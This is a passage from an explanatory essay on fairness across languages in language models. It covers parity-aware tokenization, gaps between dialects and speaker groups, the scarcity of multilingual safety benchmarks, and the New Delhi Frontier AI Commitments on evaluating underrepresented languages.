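In *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025) treat the number of tokens each language needs for the same content as a matter of fairness, and measure the inequality with the Gini coefficient. They also change the procedure that creates it. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token. It counts pairs over the whole training text, so most merges benefit the languages with the most text.

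At each step, the new version compares how many tokens the current tokenizer produces for parallel sentences from FLORES to find the language with the worst compression. It then merges the most frequent pair in that language's text, so each of the thousands of merges gives priority to the worst-off language. This lowered the Gini coefficient of token counts across languages by up to 89%, with little effect on the total number of tokens. Models trained with the new tokenizers did about as well as others on 12 multilingual benchmarks.

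The Gini coefficient would also fall if the tokenizer simply became worse for English, the token version of the equal but poor classifier. The small effect on total tokens suggests that this did not happen on any large scale. However, the method has to be in place before pretraining, so it can't lower costs for users of an existing model.

Khanuja and colleagues also score models on speed and memory use, because people in poorer regions may not have a device that can run a large model, however accurate it is in their language.

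### Differences within a language

A single score per language treats all its speakers as one group. Blasi and colleagues studied question answering for spoken varieties of Swahili and Arabic. The systems were about 10% less useful to coastal Swahili speakers in Tanzania than to speakers in Kenya. They performed similarly across the Arabic dialects, but worse on all of them than on Modern Standard Arabic. SIB-200 can't show the Swahili difference because it has only one version of Swahili. It is also a weak test of the Arabic gap, since some of its dialect versions are nearly identical to its Standard Arabic version.

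Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022), in *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, tested whether mBERT, XLM-R and mT5 work equally well for different groups of speakers. They used fill-in-the-blank examples in four languages, collected from participants balanced by gender and by whether they were native speakers. The models did about equally well for all groups in Spanish but showed large differences between groups in German. Both languages have plenty of pretraining text, so a small gap between languages does not mean that a model serves everyone within each language equally well.

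### Safety tests

Models may also be less safe in some languages than in others, and few published tests could detect this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and when they do, they cover only a few high-resource languages. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages.

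Uppadhyay and colleagues found only about 25 entries for safety or toxicity in all 242 datasets, almost all in better-resourced languages. Of the 23 model releases they examined, four came with multilingual safety results: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Companies can't point to published results to show that the other models are safe in Wolof or Quechua, though the lack of tests isn't evidence that those models are unsafe.

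XNLI and SIB-200 scores are a poor substitute for safety tests. A model that understands a language badly may fail to recognize a dangerous request, but it may also be unable to answer one usefully. We can't distinguish these cases by measuring how accurately the model sorts sentences by topic.

### Do the test questions matter to speakers?

Choudhury and Deshpande point out that for speakers of some languages, a predictive keyboard or speech recognition might be far more valuable than NLI. They defend tests like XNLI for comparing how well models handle different languages, but say that usefulness to people would need a different kind of measurement. Translation adds to the problem because an item translated from English tests a topic chosen for English readers.

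It is often unclear who made these choices. Only eight of the 51 audited benchmarks include information about their annotators' backgrounds, such as where they came from, and 17 include annotators' pay. Researchers created most of the datasets, while community volunteers and crowdworkers created few. Samiksha, an evaluation of healthcare chatbots, is an exception because its creators designed it with the communities concerned. Such projects cover few languages because the work is hard to repeat at scale.

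The harm caused by a benchmark gap is also mostly inferred. Blasi and colleagues warn that even a statistically significant gain on an automatic measure may not make a system more useful to anyone. The XNLI and SIB-200 papers measure accuracy and do not study people using the models. XLM-R's 22-point difference between seen and unseen languages on SIB-200 is good evidence that it would sort news badly in many languages, but it does not show how many people rely on such a system or what they lose when it fails. Finding that out would require studies of products in use, which Uppadhyay and colleagues also call for.

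### The New Delhi commitments

Governments and companies have begun to address the lack of tests. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, AI companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the companies voluntarily agreed to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian companies Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

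The second commitment calls for systems that work "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". According to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, companies will work with governments and local organizations to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for underrepresented languages. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the requirement clear but nonbinding and credit years of research and advocacy for its inclusion.

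A promise to evaluate is weaker than a promise to serve languages equally, since a company that publishes a large gap has still kept the first promise. A company that published only an average weighted by speakers could also show a high figure for India while its model failed completely in Santali. Scores for each language would let readers apply whichever standard they prefer. Uppadhyay and colleagues recommend that each model release include a standard report listing the datasets used in every language and any checks for leaked test items.

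The audit can't show whether the commitments have changed anything, because it pools model releases from 2024 to 2026. Counting only the releases since February 2026 would be a first test.
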